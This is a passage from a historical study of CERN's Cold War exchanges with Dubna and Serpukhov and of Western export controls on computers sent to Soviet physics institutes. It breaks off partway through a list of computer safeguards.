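Nuclear material needs closer checks than a linear accelerator because small amounts are easier to move. CERN holds some thorium, uranium and plutonium for research. Under treaties with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), states accept safeguards to prevent or quickly detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. CERN is not directly subject to these treaties, but it helps its host states, France and Switzerland, meet their obligations to the IAEA.

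In 2023 CERN put its practice in writing for the first time, in a Nuclear Safeguards Policy. The policy commits CERN to protecting, controlling and accounting for the nuclear material on its site, and allows its use "for peaceful purposes only", citing the founding convention. Staff must justify any use of the material and keep it to a minimum. The policy provides a named controller and accounts that someone can check, which Article II does not, but it covers only nuclear material.

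People are much harder to track. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, describes CERN's practice in a chapter of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025). About 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries carry out most of the experiments. CERN's agreements with non-member countries restrict the results of the cooperation to non-military use, and the agreements for individual experiments contain similar wording. Ellis admits that it is difficult to monitor whether every visiting scientist complies.

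CERN has more control over which institutes it works with. Ellis writes that when an institute does both civilian and military research, CERN cooperates only with the civilian side, and only if a fence separates the two groups. CERN has also turned institutes away, including one that it discovered, through its own checks, had worked on ballistic missiles. In another case, a Director-General broke off talks with a research group over its work on military lasers, which CERN learned about because the group mentioned it during a visit.

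## Dubna and the first exchanges of physicists, 1955–1966

The laboratory that became CERN's first Soviet partner began as part of the atomic bomb project. On 26 January 1946 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote to Lavrenty Beria, who ran it for Stalin, asking for a cyclotron more powerful than the American physicist Ernest Lawrence's. According to a JINR history of the site, Kurchatov wrote that such a machine might produce new elements and lead to atomic energy from cheaper sources than uranium. The government approved the cyclotron that August in a secret resolution.

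Prisoners from a labour camp worked under armed guard on the site, a waterlogged forest beside the Volga. The government called the place the Hydrotechnical Laboratory for secrecy. One of Beria's officials reported regularly on the builders' progress. The accelerator first ran on 13 December 1949, in time for Stalin's seventieth birthday. By then the government had also decided to build the much larger machine that later reached 10 GeV.

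So at least one weapons programme did pay for a large accelerator. Kurchatov may have believed in the cheaper source of energy, or may have picked the argument most likely to persuade Beria. The government's later actions are better evidence of the accelerator's military value. It declassified the settlement in 1954, named it Dubna, and two years later handed both accelerators to an institute with many foreign staff. Governments rarely do that with equipment their weapons depend on, so the first accelerator had probably produced little that the bomb designers needed to hide.

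### Why Moscow built its own institute

Many of the Soviet physicists who pressed for this opening had worked on the bomb. *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, by Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, describes how they used the political credit this work had earned them to lobby for foreign contacts after Stalin died in 1953. Their chance came in August 1955, when the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. The conference followed President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal to share civilian nuclear technology while keeping weapons secret. There, Dmitry Blokhintsev described the world's first nuclear power station, which he had directed, and Vladimir Veksler spoke publicly for the first time about the 10 GeV accelerator.

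Soviet delegates also asked informally about joining CERN, according to an official's memoir that Hof and colleagues cite, and CERN scientists turned them down. CERN had decided to admit no new members for at least two years. But physicists from France and Yugoslavia, both member states, were encouraging Poland to consider joining. The mixed messages raised suspicions that someone had invited Poland to divide the Eastern bloc.

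In November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the ministry that ran atomic weapons and energy, sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a top-secret note. He argued that the United States had orchestrated CERN's creation and, though not a member, would make extensive use of its results and scientists. He also thought that paying for equipment in Geneva would not guarantee access to it in case of "possible complications". Hof and colleagues take this to mean that Switzerland might not stay neutral.

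CERN's rule against military work did not resolve either objection. CERN had to publish its results, so the Americans could use them, although Soviet physicists could read the same papers. The rule also gave Moscow no assurance that its scientists would still be admitted in a crisis.

Vannikov therefore proposed an eastern institute under Soviet control. The note already suggested that this institute could agree with CERN to exchange data and let each laboratory's staff work at the other.

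The Central Committee agreed in January 1956 and sent out invitations. It repeated the warning about American influence at CERN in most of them, but left it out of the one to Yugoslavia, a CERN member. It assured all the recipients that an eastern institute would not isolate them, because its powerful accelerator would give them a secure basis for working with the capitalist West. India and Yugoslavia did not send delegates. The other states founded JINR in Moscow on 26 March. The Soviet Union paid 47% of the budget, China 20%, and the smaller members between 1% and 7% each.

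The proposed name was the Eastern Institute for Nuclear Research. The delegates voted to drop "Eastern" and suggested "International", hoping to play down the division of Europe and make it easier for other states to join. The Central Committee settled on "Joint". CERN's founders had likewise taken "European" out of their membership clause. Neither change made the membership much more mixed.

### The French got there first

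A French scientist was working at Dubna several years before anyone from CERN. The connection came through Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, who were both close to the French Communist Party. On a visit to the Soviet Union in June 1945, Frédéric had proposed joint nuclear research and offered information about the American bomb project that he had obtained through former students. Beria already had this information from other sources and suggested only a limited exchange through the Academy of Sciences.

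Hof and colleagues write that Frédéric was later among the first foreigners to work at Dubna, while the military still controlled it. JINR's history of the site mentions only a visit in May 1958, after the institute had opened.

In February 1956 Irène Joliot-Curie asked whether a group from her laboratory could tour Soviet institutes and whether one person could work at Dubna's smaller accelerator. Her new institute was about to get a similar 150 MeV machine. The Soviet party leadership approved on 5 March, three weeks before JINR's founders signed their agreement, and the visitor stayed for a year on the Soviet payroll. JINR and France later agreed to exchange physicists and accelerator experts for short visits, and extended the arrangement to more French institutions.

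Nobody seems to have asked the French for an equivalent favour. But the Soviet leadership had political reasons to be generous, since the Joliot-Curies were famous, sympathetic and opposed to American influence in European science. Their case shows how quickly Soviet leaders could act when they trusted the people asking, but it is weak evidence of what a politically neutral laboratory could have obtained. France was still ahead of CERN in 1966, when it signed its own agreement for access to the new accelerator at Serpukhov.

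### Three visitors in July 1960

The idea of an exchange with CERN came from Marian Danysz, a Polish physicist who was one of JINR's first two vice-directors. Lock, who later ran the exchanges from CERN's side, recalls in *Collaboration CERN-JINR (Dubna) and CERN-USSR 1955-1975* (1975) that Danysz visited Geneva in late 1957 and suggested short visits by physicists and accelerator experts.

Danysz had already taken part in a cheaper kind of cooperation. In October 1955 the British physicist Cecil Powell sent packages of photographic material up by balloon over northern Italy to record cosmic rays, fast particles from space. Studying the tracks was slow, so Powell gave two of the five packages to groups in Moscow and Warsaw, including Danysz's. These groups passed plates on to Budapest, Prague, Krakow and Zeuthen, near East Berlin. Stange (2002), in *How European physics reached across the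 Wall*, notes that Powell had travelled to Moscow to arrange this with the silent consent of the British Foreign Office.

Visits took longer to arrange. CERN was busy finishing its proton synchrotron, and West Germany refused to recognise East Germany as a state. West German delegates feared that East German physicists would come to Geneva through Dubna and that East Germany would treat this as a step towards recognition. CERN dates the next real progress to February 1959, when Nikolai Bogolubov of JINR wrote to the Director-General. In December the CERN Council heard that every delegation favoured exchanges "provided they were reciprocal", and it approved them the next day.

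By then CERN had the better machine. Dubna had held the energy record when Danysz made his suggestion. A Soviet visitor later gave John Adams, who led the construction of CERN's synchrotron, a bottle of vodka to drink when the machine broke that record, which it did on 24 November 1959. JINR's newspaper, *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*, recounts that Adams sent the bottle back with a photograph of the proton beam sealed inside. CERN's beam had about 2.5 times the energy of Dubna's and 50 times the intensity, so the Soviet side now had more to gain from a visit than in 1957.

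Three physicists from Dubna arrived at CERN on 18 July 1960 and stayed for six months. Their visit required no new equipment or joint project. According to CERN, Vladimir Meshcheryakov and Rostislav Ryndin joined the theory division and continued projects they had begun at home. Yuri Sherbakov, an experimentalist, helped run the smaller of CERN's two accelerators.

Lock writes that two physicists and an accelerator expert from CERN reached Dubna seven months later. Hof and colleagues describe two CERN researchers who went for six months after Adams and Blokhintsev agreed in 1961 to continue the exchange. These are probably separate visits, since CERN did not invite staff to apply for the second until August 1961. The applicants were interested in accelerator design and in bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. A year later, visitors from CERN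 were taking their families and needed basic Russian. They worked on theory, nuclear physics, data handling and detectors.

The West German fear came true almost at once. JINR's second group reached CERN in autumn 1961, weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and included an East German, Walter Zöllner. The exchange survived, largely because Victor Weisskopf, CERN's new Director-General, kept it separate from diplomacy. When a senior East German physicist asked in 1962 whether two young scientists could come, Weisskopf consulted the Council, then replied that CERN could accept requests from individual institutes but not from the governments of non-member states.

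This let both German governments avoid the question of recognition. The institute at Zeuthen later sent a physicist, Arnold Meyer, to CERN for a year, and he set off a few days before the party committee in East Berlin approved the trip. CERN usually paid for such stays out of a budget for visitors from non-member states. Weisskopf also had no objection to giving Zeuthen films of particle tracks from CERN's bubble chambers, so East German physicists could take part in an experiment from home.

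From 1963 CERN also sponsored trips to Dubna by scientists from its member states. Until 1966 the exchange between the two laboratories mostly consisted of a few people at a time doing ordinary work at the host laboratory. That year both laboratories judged the exchange useful, and CERN was already negotiating a much larger one with Serpukhov.

### The American exchange

The United States and the Soviet Union had an exchange agreement before CERN and JINR did. The Lacy–Zarubin agreement of January 1958, named after its negotiators, covered culture and education as well as science. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on its renewal dates a further memorandum on atomic energy to 24 November 1959, coincidentally the day CERN broke Dubna's record.

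Hof and colleagues blame the slow progress that followed partly on strict reciprocity. Each government wanted to exchange equivalent specialists and resources, and to receive as much information as it gave. A physicist who wanted to spend six months abroad therefore had to wait for officials to find a match. The first long working stay in high-energy physics that they document came in 1970, when six Americans went to Serpukhov for six months. CERN had arranged the same kind of stay with Dubna about nine years earlier.

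Veksler joked that physics used to come in two kinds, experimental and theoretical, but now had a third, "diplomatic physics". The exchanges also depended on relations between the two governments. In November 1963 a group of Soviet scientists was due to tour American laboratories just after Moscow had arrested Frederick Barghoorn, a Yale professor. According to an official account in the files of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, nobody knew whether the scientists would come until Moscow released Barghoorn on 16 November. The group landed in New York the same day.

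The CERN–Dubna exchange gives some support to the idea that exchanges work better when they are small and neither side counts visitors too carefully. Three visitors cost little, a failed visit would have embarrassed few people, and the two sides could send different kinds of specialist without renegotiating anything. Weisskopf could also settle many questions himself that in Washington or Moscow would have gone to a foreign ministry.

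However, the comparison is weak. CERN's members had also insisted on reciprocity, even if the laboratory applied it loosely. CERN was slower to start. Its first visitors arrived more than two and a half years after Danysz's suggestion, whereas an American team of high-energy physicists toured the Soviet Union in May 1960, six months after the atomic memorandum. The Soviet Union announced that same month that it had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The American programme was also much broader. The Russian International Affairs Council counts 124 joint projects in its first year and a half, in fields from molecular physics to veterinary medicine.

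Secrecy may have mattered more than bookkeeping. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records Eisenhower suggesting to John McCone, head of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, that each country place a few scientists in the other's installations for up to a year. McCone thought six months might be feasible, but warned that at some sites the Soviets could only visit, because they would be too close to people doing secret work.

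CERN did no secret work anywhere on its site. The laboratories at Dubna were still classified at the time of the 1955 Geneva conference, and the Soviet government had to open them before an exchange with CERN could begin. Excluding military work can therefore make an exchange easier even when it does nothing to win a rival's trust, because the host does not have to keep visitors away from classified areas. Some American officials saw this advantage. In 1962, one at the Atomic Energy Commission argued that a new accelerator would let the United States make formal arrangements with laboratories such as CERN and Dubna. The accelerator it eventually built was at an unclassified laboratory in Illinois that became Fermilab.

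## Joint work at Serpukhov and its political limits, 1967–1991

During a boat trip on the Volga in the summer of 1964, Victor Weisskopf, CERN's Director-General, and Anatoly Logunov, who ran the new Soviet institute at Serpukhov, first discussed working together. According to Lock, reaching an agreement took three more years. The plan was much bigger than the exchange with Dubna. CERN would build heavy equipment for a Soviet state laboratory, ship it there and send teams to use it.

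### What each side wanted

CERN wanted higher energies. Soviet engineers had designed the Serpukhov accelerator for 70 GeV, while CERN's largest machine ran at 28 GeV and the best American one at 33 GeV. The United States was planning a 200 GeV accelerator, but it was years away. In November 1965 Bryan Montague, a CERN engineer, told Weisskopf that with access to Serpukhov, CERN's physicists could work in the energy range of the new American machine's first experiments before that machine started.

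The Soviet side wanted instruments, and when Logunov's deputy, Roman Sulyaev, visited CERN in January 1965, he was particularly interested in its radio-frequency separator, which was about a month old. Protons hitting a target produce a mixture of particles, but physicists usually want to study one kind at a time. Magnets can select particles with the same momentum, and a separator then sorts these by mass, using the fact that heavier ones travel slightly more slowly. It pushes the beam sideways with a rapidly alternating field, then pushes it again further along. By then the heavier particles have fallen behind the lighter ones, so the two pushes cancel for one kind but not the other, and a block of metal can stop the unwanted kind.

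CERN's leaders also had political hopes for the project. Hof and colleagues quote Gilberto Bernardini, an Italian physicist on CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, who described it in 1967 as "of a political rather than scientific nature". Bernardini thought it might improve international relations, but worried about asking his government for a large sum if the scientific benefit was doubtful.

France moved first because President Charles de Gaulle wanted closer ties with Moscow and was at odds with Washington over NATO and Vietnam. The United States had tightened its visa rules for French physicists, and Weisskopf complained in 1965 of a "little cold war between France and the USA". In June 1966 de Gaulle and the Soviet head of state agreed to cooperate in science and technology, including atomic research, space and colour television. CERN Courier dates the agreement on joint research at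 Serpukhov to 11 October that year.

France's main contribution was Mirabelle, a liquid-hydrogen bubble chamber built by a team at Saclay, near Paris. CERN Courier's *Mirabelle’s 30th anniversary celebrated in Russia* (1999) describes a structure measuring 11 by 5 by 14 metres, with about 3,000 tons of equipment around a useful volume of only 6 cubic metres. Panoutsopoulos's *Investigating CERN’s Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War* describes how the chamber was taken to Serpukhov piece by piece. More than a hundred French researchers and family members lived beside the laboratory in an area known as the "French village". The chamber took its first photographs in June 1971 and produced more than three million in all.

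### The agreement of 4 July 1967

Bernard Gregory, who succeeded Weisskopf in 1966, signed CERN's agreement with the Soviet state committee for atomic energy in Moscow. CERN promised to design, build, install and start up two systems at Serpukhov. One was a separator for kaons, particles about half as heavy as a proton, with energies up to about 36 GeV. The other was a fast ejection system, which uses magnets to send a short burst of protons out of the ring and into a target.

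In return, CERN could run experiments with electronic detectors at Serpukhov and take bubble chamber film home to analyse. Mixed teams from CERN, its member states and the Soviet Union would do this work under a joint committee with six scientists from each side.

The collaboration was to last five years from the time CERN's equipment first worked satisfactorily, but the physicists began work before then. The joint committee first met in October 1967, just as the accelerator came into operation, and provisionally chose an experiment that needed neither the separator nor the ejection system. CERN's detectors left Geneva in July 1968. Most of them returned by air a year later, and the same aeroplane then took the apparatus for the second experiment to the Soviet Union.

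Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969) noted that Western and Soviet scientists had never collaborated on the same instrument with both groups supplying part of the apparatus. The team also made a discovery while measuring total cross-sections, which express how likely two particles are to interact. Most cross-sections stayed constant above 30 GeV, but the one for positive kaons hitting protons rose by a few per cent between 15 and 55 GeV. Physicists called this the "Serpukhov effect". Later measurements at higher energies, at CERN and in the United States, found the same rise for protons and other particles of their family. Bernardini's worry about the physics return proved mistaken, at least for the first few years.

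The large equipment came too late for CERN to benefit from Serpukhov's energy record. CERN sent it east in 1970 and 1971, mostly by road, and the complete beam first ran in May and June 1972. By then the new American accelerator had taken the record, reaching 200 GeV on 1 March. CERN therefore gained most of its head start from its early detector experiments, which cost far less than the systems it had promised to build.

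### Why equipment was not enough

In January 1970 Gregory wrote to Logunov that Soviet physicists had to be at CERN to understand how to operate the apparatus. Hof and colleagues describe this as a reliance on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. An engineer can read the manual for a separator and still not know which faults matter or what a normal signal looks like when conditions are poor.

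CERN organised the work accordingly. Mixed teams helped to build and test the separator in Geneva, and CERN fully assembled and tested all the equipment before shipping it. Many of its engineers and technicians then moved to Protvino to help install it. At one point about 100 people from CERN were living there, including wives and children. Their move is better evidence than Gregory's letter, because CERN would probably not have sent so many families to the Moscow region if a set of drawings had been enough.

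The exchange became much larger than the earlier one with Dubna. Lock estimates that about 50 Soviet scientists came to CERN each year between 1968 and 1975, while about 90 a year went to the Soviet Union from CERN and its member states. CERN's engineers also used their experience with the ejection system when they designed CERN's next accelerator.

The need for tacit knowledge limits what publication can achieve. Soviet physicists could read CERN's published results, but that did not enable anyone to run a separator. A laboratory can therefore publish everything and still decide who will soon be able to use its methods, because it chooses whom to train. For the same reason, a government worried about an instrument has to consider visitors as well as shipments of equipment. The shipments needed export licences, which became a separate dispute.

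### Competition for Soviet partners

American physicists also wanted to work at Serpukhov. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a joint experiment there in 1966. The next year he offered mixed teams and American equipment, on terms similar to CERN's agreement. Paul McDaniel, the commission's director of research, thought experience at Serpukhov's energies would help plan the 200 GeV accelerator.

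The talks stalled in 1968 for reasons Hof and colleagues could not find in the records. On 30 November 1970 the two governments signed an agreement linking Serpukhov with the future Fermilab in Illinois. Like CERN's agreement, it ran for five years, but it required strict equality. Seven Soviet scientists would bring equipment and their families to Illinois for a year, and seven American scientists would work at Serpukhov with American equipment.

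In 1970 Philip Handler, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, proposed that American and Soviet physicists study designs for the next generation of accelerators together, without the Europeans. He was annoyed that Soviet and European laboratory directors had been meeting to discuss future machines since 1967. His complaint was already partly out of date, because according to Lock, Americans had attended the third of these meetings, in Georgia in September 1969.

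Weisskopf protested against the plan, which he wrongly blamed on the Russians. In June 1971 Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, rejected a working group of two. The rejection suited Soviet interests, because Moscow could get more from two Western partners than from one.

Hof and colleagues call the American attitude "jealousy" and argue that competition for partners helped the exchanges grow. The documents support this view of Handler, who saw the bilateral plan as a response to CERN's plans for a bigger machine. They are less clear about the physicists, who had good reason to want access to the world's most powerful accelerator whatever the Europeans were doing. Gregory told Wolfgang Panofsky, the director of an American accelerator laboratory, about CERN's negotiations while they were still under way, which suggests that he did not see him as a bitter rival.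 Panofsky proposed that they keep each other informed but negotiate separately.

### The protocol of 1975

Once the American accelerator had overtaken Serpukhov, the Soviet Union had less to offer. Meanwhile, Soviet physicists wanted to use the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), a ring CERN was building that was planned for 300 GeV and later 400 GeV. CERN had made financial concessions to get into Serpukhov in 1967, but its member states now talked of sharing the costs, and Willibald Jentschke, one of its two Directors-General, wanted Soviet teams to bring equipment. An administrator reported after a trip to Moscow that "adequate budgets seemed to be available".

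The two sides signed a protocol to the 1967 agreement on 10 July 1975. It provided for joint experiments at the SPS and other CERN machines, and at institutes of the Soviet state committee and the Academy of Sciences. But for the time being, Soviet and CERN teams could run only one joint electronics experiment at CERN at a time, with some overlap during setup. Individual visits and film sharing continued as before.

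Dubna's physicists could arrange joint work more easily. Some who were visiting CERN joined Western colleagues in proposing an SPS experiment, and the committees of CERN and JINR approved it without a new treaty. Lock supposed this was possible because CERN and JINR were both international organisations, whereas Serpukhov's teams needed the consent of the Soviet state committee.

By the mid-1970s CERN's physicists had little scientific reason to work at Serpukhov. Yves Goldschmidt-Clermont, the Belgian physicist who oversaw the practical side of the exchange, thought its diplomatic and institutional benefits were worth at least as much as its science. So the politics that Bernardini had noticed in 1967 became more important as Serpukhov's lead disappeared. In 1972, however, CERN set aside only 1% of its personnel budget for visitors from Eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union.

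### The world accelerator

The most ambitious idea of the period was a single accelerator that the whole world would build and run. Robert Wilson, who had once proposed a defence against atomic bombs, promoted the idea in 1960. A CERN observer remarked at the time that "the main breakthrough required is political". By 1974 Wilson was running the laboratory in Illinois, and he suggested merging it with CERN and Serpukhov into a World Physics Institute under a "super-council".

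Physicists discussed this idea at the directors' meetings that annoyed Handler. The meetings had begun at Riga in June 1967, at the suggestion of Nikolai Bogolubov of JINR. In New Orleans in March 1975, American, Soviet and European physicists, with two observers from Japan, agreed to study a machine too expensive for any one country or region. A group met in the Soviet Union the following year and considered a proton accelerator of at least 10,000 GeV. The accelerator was not built, but Lock (1988), in *East-West Schools of Physics*, traces the International Committee for Future Accelerators to these meetings.

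The standard account of the failure is Kolb and Hoddeson's *The Mirage of the World Accelerator for World Peace* (1992). As Hof and colleagues summarise it, physicists wanted higher energies while governments wanted a geopolitical advantage. The United States turned the effort into the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress later cancelled. The Soviet Union planned its own machine, UNK, at Serpukhov. *The IHEP UNK Project. Status and Development* (Yarba, 1990) reported that its builders were working on the first stage and meant to reach 3,000 GeV, but they never finished the machine.

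A world accelerator also needed a kind of trust that the exchanges did not. It would have had one site, or a few, and the other countries would have had to spend heavily on a machine that the host could close to them in a crisis. Boris Vannikov had raised this objection to joining CERN in 1955. At Serpukhov each side kept its own laboratory, so if the exchange broke down, CERN would lose some equipment and access for a few years but still have an accelerator.

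### Prague, Helsinki and Yuri Orlov

People often cite the exchange as proof that science can rise above politics, and their strongest evidence comes from 1968. That August, a month after CERN's detectors had left for Serpukhov, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, a member of JINR, but the joint experiment went ahead. Twenty-six people met in Austria in September for the second East–West seminar on future accelerators. The following April, CERN's leading theorist, Léon van Hove, told American colleagues that the Europeans were satisfied with the collaboration.

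Yet the invasion did make some Western scientists doubt whether they should continue exchanges with the Soviet Union at all. Hof and colleagues, in their study of protest at CERN, record that the Swiss government stopped issuing visas, which prevented a planned commemoration of Frédéric Joliot-Curie. The Serpukhov work survived partly because no government with the power to stop it did. CERN also had apparatus on Soviet soil and had spent a year building more, so leaving would have been expensive.

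In 1974 CERN clearly did let politics guide its decisions. Eastern and Western governments were negotiating over security, borders and human rights in the talks that led to the 1975 Helsinki summit. An internal CERN report acknowledged that the outcome would affect how much scientific contact with the East was permissible, and managers delayed decisions on renewing the exchange. They signed the protocol when the negotiations were nearly over, three weeks before the heads of government signed the Helsinki agreement.

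That agreement led indirectly to the exchange's hardest test. It included promises on human rights, and the Soviet accelerator physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to press his government to keep them. The authorities arrested him in 1977, and in 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. Hsia, in *Professors Protest Dissident's Arrest*, reported that 220 European and American physicists had sent a telegram of concern to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The news agency JTA reported that, after the sentence, more than 2,400 American scientists, including 13 Nobel laureates, announced that they would severely restrict their cooperation with the Soviet Union.

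Several CERN physicists who knew Orlov personally formed a Yuri Orlov Committee, with Georges Charpak among its founders, and asked leading politicians in the member states for support. In 1978 and 1981, the committee that prepares CERN Council meetings decided to discuss human rights and the Soviet exchange only outside official sessions, and kept the subject off the Council's agenda.

By 1982 the campaign had put the exchange at serious risk. That December the same committee recommended continuing it, with future access to UNK in mind, and the Council agreed in June 1983. The exchange then grew to include five more Soviet institutions, among them Moscow State University. Shortly before the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the two sides signed an agreement on expanding their work at existing accelerators, completing the design of the Large Hadron Collider and building UNK.

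The summer schools that CERN and JINR ran for young physicists were less exposed to these disputes. The first took place in Finland in 1970, with 86 students, 28 of them from JINR and its member countries. From 1971 the joint schools met every second year, including in 1981 and 1983, when the Council's committee was arguing over Orlov. The host side paid the living costs of the other side's participants, and after one school in the East and one in the West they settled any difference in cash. The schools were cheap and gave nobody access to a prized machine, which probably helped them stay on schedule.

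CERN's managers continued the exchange through an invasion and the imprisonment of a colleague, partly by keeping political objections out of its formal meetings. They still waited for governments when they thought the diplomatic climate might change. Individual scientists could refuse to take part, as many Americans did, but CERN answered to its member states.

### Did the exchange improve political relations?

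Most claims that the Serpukhov collaboration had wider effects come from people with a reason to praise it. CERN Courier's *The seeds of East-West collaboration* (1999) states that the 1967 agreement "opened the door" to wider East–West collaboration. The magazine was reporting a ceremony at which Logunov honoured CERN staff for their part in the exchange. The claim is plausible for large joint experiments, but three Dubna physicists had already come to Geneva in 1960, and France had signed its own Serpukhov agreement nine months before CERN did. At the inauguration of CERN's equipment in June 1972, Andronik Petrosyants, the head of the Soviet state committee, compared the collaboration's political significance to that of President Nixon's recent visit to Moscow, but he did not name anything that either government had done differently because of the collaboration.

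The order of events mostly suggests that politics influenced the exchange. De Gaulle's opening to Moscow came before the agreements on Serpukhov, and CERN delayed its renewal until the Helsinki talks were nearly finished. Hof and colleagues call such choices "a barometer of the political climate". Their history draws on archives in Switzerland, Germany, the United States and Russia, and contains no case of a government softening its policy because of the joint work.

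The evidence for smaller benefits is better. According to Lock, by 1975 dealings between the administrations had made visas and travel routine in both directions, and many people had become friends. Lock was not neutral, since he helped run the exchange, but he was well placed to know whether people were getting their visas.

Friendships between physicists did not always ease relations between governments. CERN physicists campaigned for Orlov partly because they knew him, and their campaign threatened the exchange that had brought many Soviet and Western physicists together. CERN's *Yuri Orlov*, an obituary by members of the committee, credits continuing international pressure with his release into exile in the United States. If that is right, the exchange may have helped Orlov because Western scientists could threaten to end it.

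Soviet records could still show that the joint work affected Moscow's policy. Hof and colleagues could not consult archives on the history of Serpukhov itself, and they report that Russia's war in Ukraine has further restricted access.

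## Export controls on instruments and computers for Soviet physics, 1967–1977

CERN could promise Moscow equipment for Serpukhov, but needed export licences to send it. Western governments had restricted trade with communist countries since 1949, and their rules covered civilian goods that might also help an army. CERN exported its detectors with little trouble. A dispute over two British computers for the same laboratory lasted about eight months, and the American president had to settle it.

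### CoCom and the rule on American parts

The United States and its allies coordinated these restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met at a secret address in Paris. It was independent of NATO and, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, was not based on a treaty. The members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each government enforced them under its own law. The British list of 1966 filled 15 pages of fine print and, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of Britain's export controls, covered munitions, atomic equipment and over 240 kinds of industrial goods.

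CoCom had controlled computers since 1958. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item could ask its government to seek an exception, which Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, describes as a one-time export for civilian purposes. Any other member could block the sale. In November 1968 Britain proposed relaxing the computer controls, citing civilian uses such as geological prospecting and population censuses. The American delegate replied that communist countries might use advanced computers to develop nuclear weapons and deliver them by missile.

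American law also controlled re-export, so a European firm could need Washington's permission to sell its own product to the East if the product contained American parts. No other CoCom member had such a rule. The rule gave the United States great influence over European computer exports, because even the British national champion, International Computers Limited (ICL), bought components from Motorola, RCA, Fairchild and other American companies.

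### How CERN's equipment got through

Switzerland did not belong to CoCom, and Hof and colleagues call it "a notorious violator of embargoes". In 1948 Swiss officials decided that an export ban applied only to unprocessed goods. On that reading, American parts could not simply be sent on to the Soviet Union, but an instrument built from them in Switzerland might be. CERN also only had to declare what it was sending.

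For one shipment to Dubna, CERN argued that foreign components made up only a small share of the total value once its own assembly and development work was included. The Swiss representative agreed that a licence should be readily available. This test suited a laboratory that built its own instruments, but it did not measure military usefulness, since even a cheap component could be something Soviet industry was unable to make.

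For the Serpukhov shipment of June 1968, CERN sorted the equipment into three groups: Swiss goods, foreign goods imported without restrictions, and foreign goods imported under restrictions. The discussion narrowed to 22 commercial components from France, Sweden, Germany, Britain, the United States and Switzerland. CERN asked its member states and the US Department of Commerce for permission. The Europeans agreed, but the Americans blocked a laser and some similar equipment, and the staff at Serpukhov had to find a replacement.

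The laser may have been a problem because lasers have many uses outside a physics laboratory, whereas most of CERN's apparatus was useful mainly to someone with a particle beam. But the US government had authority only over the American parts, so its lack of objection to the rest does not prove that it thought them harmless.

### Two British computers

Physicists needed computers to turn detector signals and millions of photographs into results, and the Soviet Union was short of computers. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union built 800 in 1970, against 16,000 in the United States. In an article reprinted in DAAD's *Einblicke / Insights* (2024), the historian Mario Daniels describes how Soviet officials negotiated in the late 1960s for two British ICL 1906A machines for the institute at Serpukhov. They were even more interested in Control Data Corporation's CDC 6600, an American machine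 about five times as fast. The United States refused a licence for the CDC 6600 in summer 1970. That November it also vetoed the British sale in CoCom, because the ICL computers contained American parts.

ICL had much more at stake than these two machines. In winter 1969 its chairman, John Wall, told the British technology minister that the company might win orders worth £50–100 million across Eastern Europe over five years. Wall particularly wanted IBM not to find out, because he expected it to lobby Washington against the licences. British electronics firms suspected that American companies wanted goods to stay on the embargo list until the Americans were ready to sell them in the East. The embargo made business difficult even without a veto. According to a press cutting in the CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy* (1971), ICL's managing director told a parliamentary committee that Soviet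 customers often insisted on ordering forbidden items, so the firm was often unsure whether it had an order.

Prime Minister Edward Heath raised the sale with President Nixon in December 1970. He later reminded Nixon of a remark at Camp David that such trade mattered much more to Britain's smaller economy than to America's. *Swimming with the coelacanth* cites the historian Frank Cain, who considers this reminder crucial.

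Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a new study in January 1971. The State Department favoured a sale with safeguards, while the Defense Department opposed it. In May, Nixon decided to allow the sale if Britain agreed to implement the safeguards effectively. On 2 July Heath announced that the Americans had withdrawn their objection. Hansard (1971), the record of the British parliament, records a price of over £5 million and Heath's promise of conditions to ensure use "solely for peaceful purposes".

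In return, Washington asked Britain to support "tight controls" on computers and technology when CoCom next reviewed its lists. Britain had wanted shorter lists, but it helped preserve the controls to gain one exception.

Safeguards made it possible to approve the sale, but they alone do not explain why Nixon changed course, because the US Atomic Energy Commission had drawn up a first list of them in November 1969, a year before the veto. Heath's appeal probably had more to do with the timing.

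### What the safeguards could detect

In March 1971 the MP Tam Dalyell asked how the government could tell whether the Soviet Union was using exported computer components for military work. According to Hansard (1971), the minister replied only that officials considered "strategic and security factors" when deciding on licences.

Dalyell had asked the right question, because an accelerator was a poor tool for a weapons programme, whoever controlled it, but a computer could do physics and weapons calculations equally well. The United States therefore restricted computer exports even to its allies. It had refused to supply IBM machines for France's hydrogen bomb programme, and Kissinger's *Redefinition of Advanced Computers* shows that in 1971 it still required special assurances before the most powerful models went to France.

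The main worry about Serpukhov was that Soviet scientists would secretly use the computers to analyse nuclear tests. An expert panel advising the White House judged that diverting less than about a quarter of the capacity, over two or more years, would not be worth the effort, and that foreign specialists working at the institute would probably notice a diversion large enough to be worthwhile. CERN's physicists were among those specialists, so the scientific exchange may itself have served as an informal safeguard.

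ICL also kept engineers on site, and its safeguards cost it £60,000–80,000 a year, or between 1.2% and 1.6% of the sale price. Daniels compiled a list of the main measures from several sales of the 1970s. Sellers did not apply all of them to every computer, and they differed a good deal in what they could reveal:

- Company staff had free access to the computer and, for the largest machines, visited every month and reported to their own government. They could check that nobody had moved the machine and could look at how it was being used that day. They could not see what it did between visits.
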